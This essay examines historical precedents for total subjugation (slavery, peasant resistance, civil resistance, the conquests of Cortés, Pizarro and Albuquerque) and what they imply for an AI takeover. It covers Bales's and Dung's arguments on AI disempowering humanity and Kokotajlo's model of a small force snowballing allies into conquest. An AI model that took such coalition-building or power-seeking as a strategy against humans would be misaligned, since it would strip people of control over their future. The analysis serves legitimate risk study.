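# Historical precedents for total subjugation and what they imply about advanced AI

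## What total subjugation means

Total subjugation is rule by one group over another that never consented to it, cannot end it, and can no longer affect what the rulers do by fighting, refusing, leaving or appealing to anyone else. Writers disagree about whether any group has ever been subjugated this completely. They also disagree about whether the answer bears on artificial intelligence (AI), since some expect AI systems that would outmatch people in most fields and might not share human aims.

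In this debate, an AI takeover means AI systems seizing power from humanity against its will. The term does not cover a general or a company using obedient AI to seize power over everybody else, although that too would leave most people powerless. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Developers train modern systems instead of writing out their goals, and training may produce goals that nobody chose. For example, a firm that wants a share-trading program to earn a decent return within the law might end up with one that pursues money without limit.

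People disagree about whether total subjugation by AI would have a historical precedent. Some argue that it wouldn't, because the weaker side has always kept some power over the stronger. Others argue that it would, because small forces such as the Spanish conquistadors have repeatedly taken over societies many times their size. A third view is that the weak kept power only while the strong needed them, and that AI could end that need. This could happen through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, without any seizure of power.

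### Power over someone and power to do something

Power over a person is the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do, while power to do something is the ability to get results, whether or not anyone else obeys. In 1774 the English dairy farmer Benjamin Jesty infected his wife and children with cowpox to protect them from smallpox. Louis XV, who ruled France, died of smallpox the same year. In *Three Notions of “Power”*, the AI researcher John Wentworth uses both cases to distinguish dominance from getting what one wants, and adds bargaining power as a third kind. Wentworth guesses that very capable AI would have little use for dominance, which he regards as a crude way for animals and people to avoid harmful fights. One commenter replied that defence, law and taxes all depend on dominance, however clever the parties are.

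One simple argument for fearing AI is invalid because it uses "power" in two senses. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) sets it out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* roughly as follows: whenever one party gains power, another loses it; AI systems will gain power; so humans will lose it. The first premise is true of domination, by which Bales means illegitimate power over others, because nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. But the usual reasons for expecting AI to gain power concern power to do things. Money, energy and computers help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. Gaining this kind of power doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and the patients can also do more than before.

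Bales offers two ways to repair the argument, and each needs extra premises.

One way to repair the argument is to suppose that AI systems also acquire power over people. They might do so to use human labour, or to stop people from switching them off or building a rival. They would have these motives only if they were strong enough to control people but still weak enough to gain from their work or fear their resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone. If AI improves fairly smoothly, it should pass through the zone. But the zone may be empty, because any system able to rule people would have nothing to gain or fear from them. Force must also serve the system better than wages or trade would.

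Under the other repair, AI systems take so much land, material and energy that people don't have enough, but they never give humans orders. This requires no Goldilocks zone, but the systems must have goals that more resources would always help them achieve. Bales contrasts a trading system for which more money is always better with one that aims only to advise on a single trade within the next minute, and so has no use for vast resources.

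Both repairs depend on broader premises: that some AI systems will pursue goals, that people will fail to control those goals, that the systems will be more capable and more numerous than humans, and that people will voluntarily hand them a good deal of power. Bales thought the case for radical disempowerment was fairly strong if the boldest of these premises hold, but that the existing arguments for them were speculative. Leonard Dung is more willing to argue for such premises. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he holds that disempowering humanity would be useful for a large range of misaligned goals, and that AI with such goals will therefore try it. Much then depends on how many of those goals resemble the limitless trading system's and how many resemble the one-minute adviser's.

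Losing power can also take different forms. Besides domination, Bales describes incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent daily lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humans lose their say in where civilisation goes. One can happen without the others. Suppose humanity kept most of the Earth and governed itself well, while AI systems took the rest of the galaxy and built a civilisation there. Humans would have almost no say in where civilisation as a whole went, but nobody would rule them. They would have lost a great deal of influence without being subjugated.

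### Why power depends on need

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom, because power is a property of a relation between two parties. A man may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. This power, he argued, equals B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba), and B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab). A party's dependence rises with how much it wants what the other controls, and falls with how easily it could get it elsewhere.

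Suppose a tenant pays £1,000 a month, and the next-best flat would be equivalent to paying £1,300 once the move and a longer journey to work are counted. Leaving would make the tenant £300 a month worse off, so the landlord can impose up to £300 worth of unwelcome terms, such as higher rent or slow repairs, before the tenant would do better to leave. A new tenant would be worth £900 a month to the landlord after the empty weeks and the agent's fee, so the present tenant can hold out for up to £100 worth of concessions, such as a better boiler. The landlord's power is 300 and the tenant's is 100, so the relation is very unequal, but each still has some power over the other. Emerson called the difference, here 200, the power advantage.

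Emerson described only which way dependence moves and gave no formula for its size. The measure in pounds follows Peter Blau's *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964), which tied dependence to the gap between what a supplier provides and the next-best alternative. Blau also noticed, writing about employers who cut wages, that using power can reduce it. If the landlord raises the rent by £250, the gap shrinks to £50, and one more demand may make the tenant leave.

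Emerson's theory allows for four ways the tenant can narrow the gap. The tenant can want the flat less, or find another landlord. The tenant can become more valuable to this landlord, for example by paying early and looking after the building. Or the tenants can act together, so that the landlord faces fifty empty flats instead of one. The landlord can also widen the gap. If equally good applicants are ready to move in tomorrow at the same rent, the landlord doesn't depend on this tenant at all, and the tenant has no power over the landlord. But the tenant is still free to leave, so power that runs only one way is not enough for total subjugation.

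Blau would have said that the tenant had no power, because he defined power as what remains after subtracting the restraints that the weaker side can impose. By that definition, two evenly matched parties have no power over each other. Emerson thought that they might have a great deal, as in an intense friendship where each can make the other do almost anything. Two historians could agree on every fact about a plantation and still disagree about whether the slaves had power, if one used Blau's definition and the other used Emerson's. Emerson's definition suits the present question better because it counts the weaker side's power. Reciprocal power is a relation in which each side can harm the other or withhold something it needs, however unequally.

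Emerson's equation is a premise of his theory, not a finding. He drew on research on small groups but meant the equation to apply to communities and nations too. It covers threats fairly easily. Blau observed that a threat creates dependence indirectly, because the victim now relies on the other party to leave them alone. The equation cannot establish that dependence always runs both ways, as it must for power to be reciprocal. Whether dependence can become one-sided is an empirical question. Some people think the weak always keep some power, while others think AI could leave the strong with no need for the weak.

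### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A weaker group can do badly in its dealings with a stronger one in several ways, only some of which involve being ruled. The arrangement over the flat is an unequal exchange, because both sides get something and either may leave, though leaving would hurt one side more than the other.

Subjugation begins when the weaker side has not agreed to the other's rule and has no means of ending it. A feudal lord, for example, was entitled to part of a peasant's labour and could bring the peasant back by force. He had far more control than a landlord has over a tenant, but he still needed the harvest. Ordinary subjugation of this kind leaves each side partly dependent on the other, so it takes a further step to become total.

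Displacement is different because the stronger side wants the land or the resources and has no use for the people. In *Marxist class analysis*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright compares European settlers in South Africa and North America, who shut indigenous people out of the land in both places. In South Africa, the settlers came to rely on those people as tenant farmers, farm labourers and later mineworkers. In North America, on Wright's account, they did not rely on Native American labour, so when Native Americans resisted, "a strategy of genocide could be pursued". Exploiters have to keep the people they exploit alive and working, which gives those people some bargaining power. Wright covers two regions and several centuries in one paragraph, so the comparison is broad, but it isolates the variable that matters in Emerson's equation, which is how much the stronger side depends on the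 weaker.

Extermination is the destruction of the group itself. It can follow displacement but is distinct from it. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, argues that settlers' drive to eliminate native society has sometimes been genocidal, but that elimination and genocide need separate names. A settler state may dissolve a people's institutions and take their land while many of them survive.

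On Emerson's account, extermination ends a power relation rather than making it complete, even though nobody remains to resist. The threat to kill may give a ruler enormous power over people, but carrying it out against everyone leaves the ruler with no one to command. The killers instead gain power to do things, such as farming the empty land. Bales likewise treats extinction separately from disempowerment, while noting that the extinct have no influence either.

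A people that conquerors wiped out is not an example of total subjugation, so someone can accept that every known genocide happened and still doubt that total subjugation ever has. But that doubt is little reason for reassurance about AI. If AI systems had no use for people, the nearest precedents might be displacement and extermination. Bales cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because their bodies contain atoms it could use for something else.

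### Four tests for a case of domination

A historical case meets the definition of total subjugation only if the weaker side could not fight, refuse, leave, or appeal to a third party.

A group can fight, in the relevant sense, if it can inflict losses on the stronger side in a conflict, even if it cannot win. Bales imagines humans with weapons destructive enough, and safe enough from a first strike, that AI systems would do better to leave the Earth alone than to risk retaliation.

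Refusal should count only if the ruler would lose something by it, because almost anyone can refuse. Blau pointed out that a person under threat may choose the punishment over obedience, and that only direct physical coercion takes the choice away. But a refusal that harms only the person refusing gives them no hold over the ruler. Workers usually do have some hold, since they control how hard they work and, as Wright observes, making them work harder means paying for supervision and punishment. The number of workers who refuse also matters, because a large employer can easily spare one worker but can hardly spare the whole workforce.

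People who leave a ruler free themselves and deprive the ruler of whatever they provided, but they need somewhere to go and must be able to bear the hardship of leaving. Serfs could hope to find a place beyond their lord's reach, whereas a worldwide AI takeover might leave no such place.

A third party may be a rival power, a court, or the other people the ruler depends on. In Emerson's example, a university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the same colleagues would side with the lecturer. The equivalent for humanity might be an alliance with some AI systems against others, which Bales thinks is possible if no single system has an overwhelming lead.

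The fact that a population is quiet does not settle any of these tests. Emerson described how people may respond to a stronger party's demands by changing their own values, which makes obedience less painful but leaves the balance of power unchanged. He suspected that something like this happened among members of low castes. The relevant evidence is what the ruler stood to lose if the ruled had acted, and whether they could have acted together. The answer may also differ between an individual and a nation, since a prisoner in chains may fail all four tests even when the nation outside the prison passes them all.

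## The view that the weaker side always keeps some power

A ruler needs other people to tax a country, guard its borders and punish its rebels, and those people could stop. Étienne de La Boétie, a young Frenchman, built a theory of tyranny on this fact in *Anti-Dictator*, written in about 1552. He asked how one man with two eyes and two hands could oppress a million people, and answered that the people lent him theirs. They spied for him, paid for his pleasures and fought his wars, so they could bring him down without attacking him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," La Boétie told them, and the tyrant would collapse like a giant statue without its pedestal.

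La Boétie thought people went on serving partly because they were bribed. Roman emperors gave the crowd wheat, wine and a coin, and the crowd cheered, although the gifts had been taken from its own property. But he thought tyranny depended most on the people who profited from it. Five or six favourites shared the tyrant's plunder, six hundred others profited under them, and the six hundred found offices for six thousand more. In total, almost as many people gained from tyranny as would have preferred to be free.

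The chain is the most convincing part of the theory, and it undermines the advice. La Boétie said that he wouldn't urge people to act if gaining their freedom required any sacrifice. But the first people to disobey do suffer for it, because the six thousand still have an interest in punishing them. If everybody refused at once, the tyrant would have nobody to enforce his orders. No subject can be sure that the rest will refuse, though, so each may keep obeying a tyrant whom nearly all of them hate.

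La Boétie also allowed an exception for people who have to yield to force. He wrote that nobody should be surprised when a nation obeys after losing a war, as Athens obeyed the Thirty Tyrants. A Spartan garrison supported the Thirty, so they relied less on Athenians to keep order. Rulers who can bring in soldiers from elsewhere need less from the people they rule. Hannah Arendt later thought that robot soldiers could remove that need altogether.

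The German sociologist Georg Simmel looked for the subordinate's power in each order and threat, whereas La Boétie had looked for it in mass refusal. In *The Sociology of Georg Simmel*, he argued, as Blau later did, that a threat leaves people free to disobey if they accept the punishment. He also thought that rulers limit their own power. For example, a despot who announces twenty lashes for theft has implied that he won't hang thieves. He may break his word, but his subjects now have a commitment to hold him to. In an earlier version of the argument, *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology*, Simmel compared completely one-sided rule to a person's use of a lifeless object, and thought that it would "scarcely occur among human beings".

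Being free to disobey and suffer the consequences gives people no power over a ruler who loses nothing when they disobey. Part of Simmel's claim is also true by definition. He counted a relation as social only if influence ran in both directions, so when one person became a mere tool for another, like a carpenter's bench, he concluded that no society existed between them. His examples are good evidence that one-sided rule is rare, but they cannot prove that it is impossible.

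Rulers may also try to end their dependence on subordinates. Simmel told a story about a German prince who asked his minister whether a certain official was indispensable. When the minister said yes, the prince replied, "Then we shall let him go," because he could not use indispensable servants. Under Emerson's rule that one side's power equals the other's dependence, an official the prince could not do without had power over him.

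### When a relation of power freezes

In a 1984 interview included in *Ethics*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault made freedom part of the definition of power. He used the word for attempts to direct what other people do, which make sense only if those people could do something else. He counted even seemingly total power over another person as power only while that person could still jump out of the window or kill the master. He thought a person completely at someone else's disposal would have become a thing, and the relation would no longer be one of power.

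Under Foucault's definition, the word "power" no longer applies when resistance becomes impossible. People often misread this as a promise that resistance will always exist. He called what remains without it a "state of domination", in which one side has used economic, political or military means to block any reversal. His example was marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could deceive her husband, take his money or refuse him sex, but none of this ever changed which of them was in charge.

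Foucault was unclear about whether domination is a kind of power or something else. Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, finds support for both readings. Foucault once said that slavery was not a power relationship when the slave was in chains, which puts domination outside power. But he also gave the example of a wife who still had a little freedom, which suggests a scale running from open contests, where the parties can easily change places, to relations that nobody can resist or reverse. Freyenhagen thinks the scale makes better sense of Foucault's work as a whole. Both readings allow for total subjugation at the extreme, so anyone who quotes Foucault against the possibility has misread him. Whether anyone has ever put a whole population in that position and kept it there remains an open question.

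### Resistance that avoids notice

Peasants seldom rebel openly, because open rebellion usually gets them killed. The American political scientist James C. Scott came to doubt that their silence meant consent, partly because of what he saw in Sedaka, a Malaysian rice-growing village where he did fieldwork from 1978 to 1980. The poorer villagers dragged their feet, pretended to comply, and spoke badly of the rich behind their backs. Scott's *Everyday forms of peasant resistance* groups such behaviour with pilfering, desertion, arson and sabotage as "everyday resistance".

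Scott (1989), in *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, paired these quiet methods with open ones that pursue similar ends. Squatters can quietly occupy a plantation one plot at a time or invade it openly as a crowd. Soldiers can desert or mutiny, and hungry people can pilfer from a granary or storm it. The quiet method gets people some land, safety or grain without asking anyone to recognise their right to it.

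This kind of resistance also avoids the problem that defeats La Boétie's advice, because a deserter doesn't need to know that anyone else will desert. If enough soldiers slip away separately, the army falls apart just as it would in a mutiny. But the method depends on rulers not seeing much of what their subjects do. *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, a later assessment of Scott's work, includes among his main insights that dominant classes often don't know what is happening beneath them. Better surveillance would remove much of this protection.

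According to the same assessment, Scott cared little about whether resisters acted on principle. A labourer who steals rice because he is hungry can count as resisting. This definition is so broad that almost any unequal society will contain some resistance, so finding it is weak evidence of how much power the poor have.

Scott recounts in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) that combine harvesters took over most of the rice harvest in Sedaka in the late 1970s, and the poor lost much of their paid work. Women who transplanted rice seedlings tried to boycott the farmers who hired the machines, but gave way when those farmers threatened to bring in outside labourers. The poor could still steal and gossip, but they could no longer threaten to leave the crop standing, because the farmers had stopped needing them to cut it.

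### Slavery as the hardest human case

A master could beat slaves, sell them and separate them from everyone they knew, so slavery is the hardest human test for the claim that the weaker side always keeps some power. In *Slavery and social death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson compared slavery in sixty-six societies and defined it as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons".

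Natal alienation is the loss of every claim that comes with birth. Slaves had parents and children, and often loved them, but nobody else had to respect those ties. They belonged to society only through their master, which is why Patterson called their condition social death. Dishonour meant that slaves had no standing in other people's eyes for a master to offend. Together these conditions left a slave with few people to ask for help. Masters backed both with violence. In *The Unfree*, a review of Patterson's book in Commentary, Robert Nisbet stressed that a master might soften or disguise his power over a slave but always had it ready to use.

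Patterson nevertheless concluded that the master depended on the slave as a parasite depends on its host. Masters hid this by describing the slave as the dependent one. The degree of dependence varied greatly. A family with two domestic slaves could have freed them and lived much as before, while a sugar planter would have been ruined. Masters also wanted honour. The philosopher Hegel had argued that a master could never get proper recognition from a slave, because forced respect is worth so little. Patterson answered that masters could get it from other free people.

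A parasite's need for its host does not by itself give the host any power. A tapeworm dies without its host, but the host cannot bargain with it by threatening to withhold food. Slaves had more power than that because they could work badly, run away or kill the overseer. But if one slave died or fled, a planter who could buy a replacement lost at most roughly the price of another slave and the time it took to train them. Slaves had far more power if they could act together, so how much power they kept depends largely on whether social death prevented that.

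In *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery*, Vincent Brown argues that historians have taken the phrase "social death" too literally. He describes a 1786 voyage of the slave ship *Hudibras*, during which a woman whom the other captives admired as a speaker and singer died. The crew drove the women below deck before they could see her body go into the sea, which caused an uproar. These captives had lost their families and homes, yet within one voyage they had formed a community with its own respected members and were willing to confront an armed crew over a funeral.

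### What revolts cost the slave traders

Some captives went beyond protest and revolted. *Resisting Slavery*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarises the historian David Richardson's findings from European shipping records covering more than 27,000 slaving voyages. Between about 1650 and 1860, he found at least 485 acts of collective violence against the traders: 392 revolts on board and 93 attacks from the shore by Africans who were apparently free. They involved more than 360 ships, or between 1 and 2 per cent of the voyages.

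That figure is certainly too low, because many records leave out what happened on board. In *The Costs of Coercion*, Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson (2001) used logbooks from Nantes, France, to make a better estimate. They found that about 8.6 per cent of the ships that returned to Nantes had experienced a revolt or an attack, and estimated that 8 to 10 per cent of all slaving voyages had some form of insurrection.

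Nearly all of these revolts failed. Most rebels died on board or were recaptured by European or African slavers. Even on the few ships that got back to Africa, slavers often seized the people on board and resold them. In *If We Must Die*, Taylor (2009) examined nearly five hundred shipboard rebellions and likewise found that crews crushed most of them quickly, though captives occasionally took the ship and reached freedom.

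The failed revolts still cost traders money, because measures to prevent them, such as doubling the number of crew, made each crossing more expensive. Richardson estimated that resistance therefore saved about 600,000 Africans from being shipped to America in the long eighteenth century, and about a million over the whole history of the trade. Traders embarked at least 11 million people and, on these figures, would have embarked about 12 million without resistance, so resistance reduced the trade by about a twelfth. Nobody can count people who never boarded a ship, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how many more captives planters would have bought at a lower price. But even if the estimate is twice the true number, revolts that almost always failed spared hundreds of thousands of people.

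Revolts by captives on slave ships did not protect all regions of Africa equally. Captives from Upper Guinea, in the far west of Africa, made up about 10 per cent of those shipped but were responsible for 40 per cent of the revolts. Nearly half of all captives came from the Congo basin and Angola, but they were responsible for only 10 per cent. Revolts per captive were therefore about twenty times as common among people from Upper Guinea. Traders seem to have noticed the difference. Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson found evidence that they avoided Upper Guinea and Gabon, and relied on those markets only between 1751 and 1775, when war disrupted the others. Since traders still wanted captives, some of the protection that rebels won for their own regions probably came at the expense of people elsewhere.

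The revolts also depended on mistakes by the crews. Revolts were more common on ships carrying fewer captive men. European crews thought women were docile, so they put fewer restraints on them and often kept them near the weapons, which let the women pass arms and supplies to the men. A more careful captain could have prevented this without giving anything up.

African rulers and merchants had much more power over European traders than the captives did. Europeans tried to set up plantations on the Gold Coast, but slaves escaped, local people rebelled and African merchants outcompeted them. Before the nineteenth century, Europeans could not seize captives in large numbers and had to buy them. Africans therefore kept a great deal of power in the Atlantic slave trade, but much of it belonged to people who were selling other Africans, and it did not help the captives on the ships.

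### How often the weaker side wins

Weaker sides sometimes win outright. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied nearly two hundred conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by population and the size of the armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its commitments elsewhere. The weaker side won about 29 per cent of the time. That figure rose from 12 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55 per cent after 1950.

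Arreguín-Toft explained these victories by strategy. A weak army usually loses to a strong one in open battle, but if it fights as guerrillas instead, the stronger side may tire of the war before it can win. The weaker side won 63 per cent of wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches, compared with 24 per cent of those in which both took the same approach.

His theory also predicts that a strong army will win if it matches guerrillas by attacking the civilians who feed and hide them. Britain did this in the South African War of 1899–1902. It burned Boer farms and put the families in concentration camps, and the guerrillas surrendered. The weaker side's success in other wars may therefore have depended partly on the stronger side's restraint.

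The 29 per cent is a doubtful general measure of what the weak can do. Arreguín-Toft had to assign one main strategy to each side, although armies often change theirs during a war. Population and troop numbers also leave out weapons, money and foreign help, and Jeffrey Record has argued that insurgents rarely win without foreign help. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson offered another explanation for the trend. They argued that nineteenth-century armies lived off the country and had to deal with local people, whereas mechanised armies brought their own supplies and never learned to tell rebels from their neighbours.

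The selection of cases is a more serious problem here. A dataset of wars leaves out peoples who submitted without a fight and peoples whom settlers exterminated without much organised fighting, so the weaker sides in it were strong enough to fight a war. Many of their victories also came from persuading a foreign power to go home. The United States could have gone on fighting in Vietnam, but it left because Americans no longer thought the war was worth fighting. A ruler with nowhere else to go, or with much more at stake, would be harder to persuade.

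Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected the best-known evidence for La Boétie's side of the argument. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) they compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Each campaign had at least a thousand participants and aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to that result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

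Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation closely resembles the argument of *Anti-Dictator*. Old people, parents and the cautious can join a strike more easily than a guerrilla band, so the average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members and the average violent one about 50,000. A large and varied crowd is more likely to include cousins and neighbours of soldiers and officials, who become reluctant to shoot and start to disobey the ruler's orders.

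Resistance succeeds much less often when a region wants to secede. None of the nonviolent campaigns for secession succeeded, and only four of the forty-one violent ones did, possibly because the central government's soldiers and officials come from elsewhere and have few relatives among the protesters. If so, these campaigns resemble La Boétie's exception for conquered nations more than his main case, and they are also closer to subjugation by an outside group.

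Critics have questioned the headline comparison. People may choose peaceful methods when a government already looks weak, and that weakness would then explain some of their success. Small campaigns that police quickly broke up are also easy to miss. Alexei Anisin has argued that the data left out relevant campaigns and counted some as nonviolent even though they involved riots and other unarmed violence.

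Chenoweth's later figures are less encouraging. According to *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 per cent did after 2010, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell over the same period from 2.7 per cent of the population to 1.3 per cent. Chenoweth blamed the lower success rate partly on this fall and partly on a growing reliance on street demonstrations instead of strikes and other methods that deprive a government of something it needs. Chenoweth also thought that governments had learned how to divide and outlast their opponents. Since this power halved in twenty years, it is unlikely to be a permanent feature of human society.

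The historical record suggests that people under even very harsh rule could usually make ruling them harder, which is a weaker claim than La Boétie's. Because rulers had to change what they did in response, most cases fell short of total subjugation in the strict sense. But resistance ends a system of rule only when the rulers lose more from it than they gain by ruling. The slave traders responded to resistance by hiring more sailors and buying captives elsewhere when they could, and they continued trading for another century.

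## The view that a small force can subjugate a large society

Revolts and strikes challenge people who already rule, so their record is weak evidence of how hard it is to become a ruler. Some conquerors took power with very few people of their own. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used three of them to argue that an AI system could take over from a weak starting position. Kokotajlo was then a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. He had read only Wikipedia articles about the conquests, and he warned readers that he was not a historian.

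Kokotajlo argued that sixteenth-century conquerors beat empires thousands of times larger than their own forces, with advantages that were real but far from godlike. They also knew little about the places they invaded and kept fighting one another. He was responding to a simple model he had met in conversations about AI, in which a conqueror needs more power than the rest of the world combined. A dangerous AI system would probably start in a laboratory with little money and no army, so under this model it could win only with godlike intelligence or technology. Anyone who doubts that such things will exist would then have little to fear.

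Kokotajlo claimed only that such conquests were "occasionally possible". One example is enough to refute the claim that something is impossible, so three conquests can refute the simple model even if small forces usually lose. But they cannot show how likely an AI system would be to win.

### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed on Mexico's Gulf coast in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 13 horses and a few cannon. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who sailed with him, remembered 508 soldiers and about a hundred sailors, so Kokotajlo's figure of 500 is right for the soldiers alone. The Aztec empire had several million subjects. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants.

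Cortés had defied the governor of Cuba by launching the expedition, and he wrecked his ships so that his men could not turn back. On the way inland he fought and then allied with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. Several thousand Tlaxcalan warriors were with the Spaniards when they entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519, although Kokotajlo's summary first mentions them in its account of 1520. Cortés took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage in his own palace and tried to rule through him.

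In the spring of 1520 a larger Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés. He marched to the coast, defeated it in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. While he was away, the Spaniards in the capital massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned to the city, Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fought their way out by night with heavy losses. They recovered in Tlaxcala while smallpox spread through the country. In May 1521 they returned to besiege the capital, which fell in August.

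Kokotajlo writes that Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the siege. Cortés himself reported a muster of just over 900 Spaniards, so the first figure is close. The second is much less certain, because nobody counted the warriors. Even at the lower figure, Cortés had about eighty native warriors for every Spaniard.

Francisco Pizarro invaded the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. This is the most reliable of Kokotajlo's figures, since the historian James Lockhart traced the men one by one in *The Men of Cajamarca* (1972). The Incas had just fought a civil war. Atahualpa, the winner, let the Spaniards reach the town of Cajamarca because they said they came in peace. He went to meet them with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards attacked from hiding, killed a great many people and seized him, and his army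 did nothing for fear that the Spaniards would kill him too.

Pizarro gave orders through the captive Atahualpa for eight months while more Spaniards arrived. He then killed Atahualpa, allied with other Inca leaders and took the capital, Cuzco. He ruled through a new emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped in 1536, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cuzco, but could not take it. The Spaniards then fought a civil war among themselves. They did not destroy the last independent Inca state until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

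Afonso de Albuquerque instead wanted to control trade in the Indian Ocean for Portugal by seizing the ports on its main routes. Portugal had little interest in ruling the countries behind them. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and some local allies, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. He took Goa, in western India, in 1510 and Malacca, on the sea route to China, in 1511. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, so merchants could still ship spices to Egypt without passing a Portuguese fort. Kokotajlo is therefore wrong to write that Albuquerque had completed the plan by that year.

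### Weapons and experience

Kokotajlo thought that better technology explained part of these victories. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel, horses or guns. But in a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he pointed out that the guns took about two minutes to reload. Many Spaniards in Mexico gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. In his original post, he asked readers to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. He doubted that they would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

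He guessed that experience was the missing factor. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and several Caribbean islands, so they had met many unfamiliar peoples, while the Aztecs and Incas had never met Europeans. Before reading about the conquests at length, he wrote down what he expected to find, and later added the results to *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*. He concluded that Pizarro had spoken to Cortés before setting out, but that the Incas had heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs. If the Inca emperor had known what happened to Moctezuma, he might not have walked into Pizarro's ambush.

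After this reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the Spaniards' most important technology, ahead of steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He also thought Cortés might not have taken Tenochtitlan without the small warships his shipbuilder made for the lake.

Kokotajlo's description of the conquerors' technology as "not that much better" suits Albuquerque more than Cortés or Pizarro. The Aztecs, for example, never quite mastered the long pikes that could have stopped a cavalry charge. Still, the people of Tenochtitlan drove Cortés out in 1520, when he had more than a thousand Spaniards with him. His weapons let him survive battles against much larger armies, but he could not have won the war without a great many allies.

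### How one victory leads to the next

In his talk, Kokotajlo described conquest as a largely diplomatic process. A conqueror persuades people to obey by winning battles and by offering them a better leader to rally around than their current ruler. In game theory, such a leader is a Schelling point, an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it too. The conqueror does not have to beat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle.

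Suppose a conqueror has 500 soldiers, each as effective in battle as ten local warriors, so the army is as strong as 5,000 local warriors. There are five towns, the stronger side always wins, and half of a defeated town's warriors then join the conqueror. For simplicity, assume that nobody dies.

| Battle | Conqueror's strength | Town's warriors | Warriors who then join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
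| 2 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 14,500 | 14,000 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 21,500 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The conqueror starts with a strength of 5,000, beats 53,000 warriors, more than ten times that number, and ends with a strength of 31,500. The original 500 soldiers now make up less than 2 per cent of the army. Under these rules, each victory multiplies the conqueror's strength by at most one and a half, but about fourteen well-chosen victories could raise it from 5,000 to more than a million. The better weapons matter most in the first battle. After that, success depends mainly on how many of the defeated join and stay.

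With the same numbers, such a conquest can also easily fail. If the first two towns had fought together, their 10,000 warriors would have beaten the conqueror at the start. If the 2,000 warriors from the first town had gone home before the fifth battle, the conqueror would have had 19,500 against 20,000 and lost. After the last battle the allies have 26,500 warriors, so they could still overthrow the conqueror if they agreed to.

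Kokotajlo noticed this last problem and asked why no ambitious local ruler had used the Spaniards, who were also divided, to come out on top. He thought the Spaniards' cunning was part of the reason, but not most of it. Distrust among the allies was probably important, because a Tlaxcalan lord who turned on Cortés had to worry about what the other native armies would do, just as La Boétie's subjects could not count on one another to disobey. The Spaniards could also expect more ships, men and horses, and nobody in Mexico could retaliate against Spain.

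In the discussion after the talk, someone asked why no empire has ever taken the whole world if conquest makes further conquest easier. Kokotajlo answered that a larger empire is harder to hold because messages take longer to arrive, there are more language barriers, and its people have less reason to stick together when their enemies are weak and far away. In the example, the share of each town's warriors who join would fall as the conqueror moves further from home. Once holding a town takes more soldiers than the town provides, each new victory makes the conqueror weaker.

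At the end of a successful conquest, the winning coalition is usually stronger than its opponents. The simple model is wrong because the coalition's leader doesn't need to have all this strength at the start.

### Disease

Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause of the Spanish victories. Smallpox and other European diseases killed much of the population of Mexico and Peru, who had no immunity, but spared most of the Spaniards. According to Barnett, an epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. If disease destroyed these empires, their fall is poor evidence of what a small advantage in weapons or cunning can do. Barnett thought the lesson for AI might be to worry about engineered pandemics.

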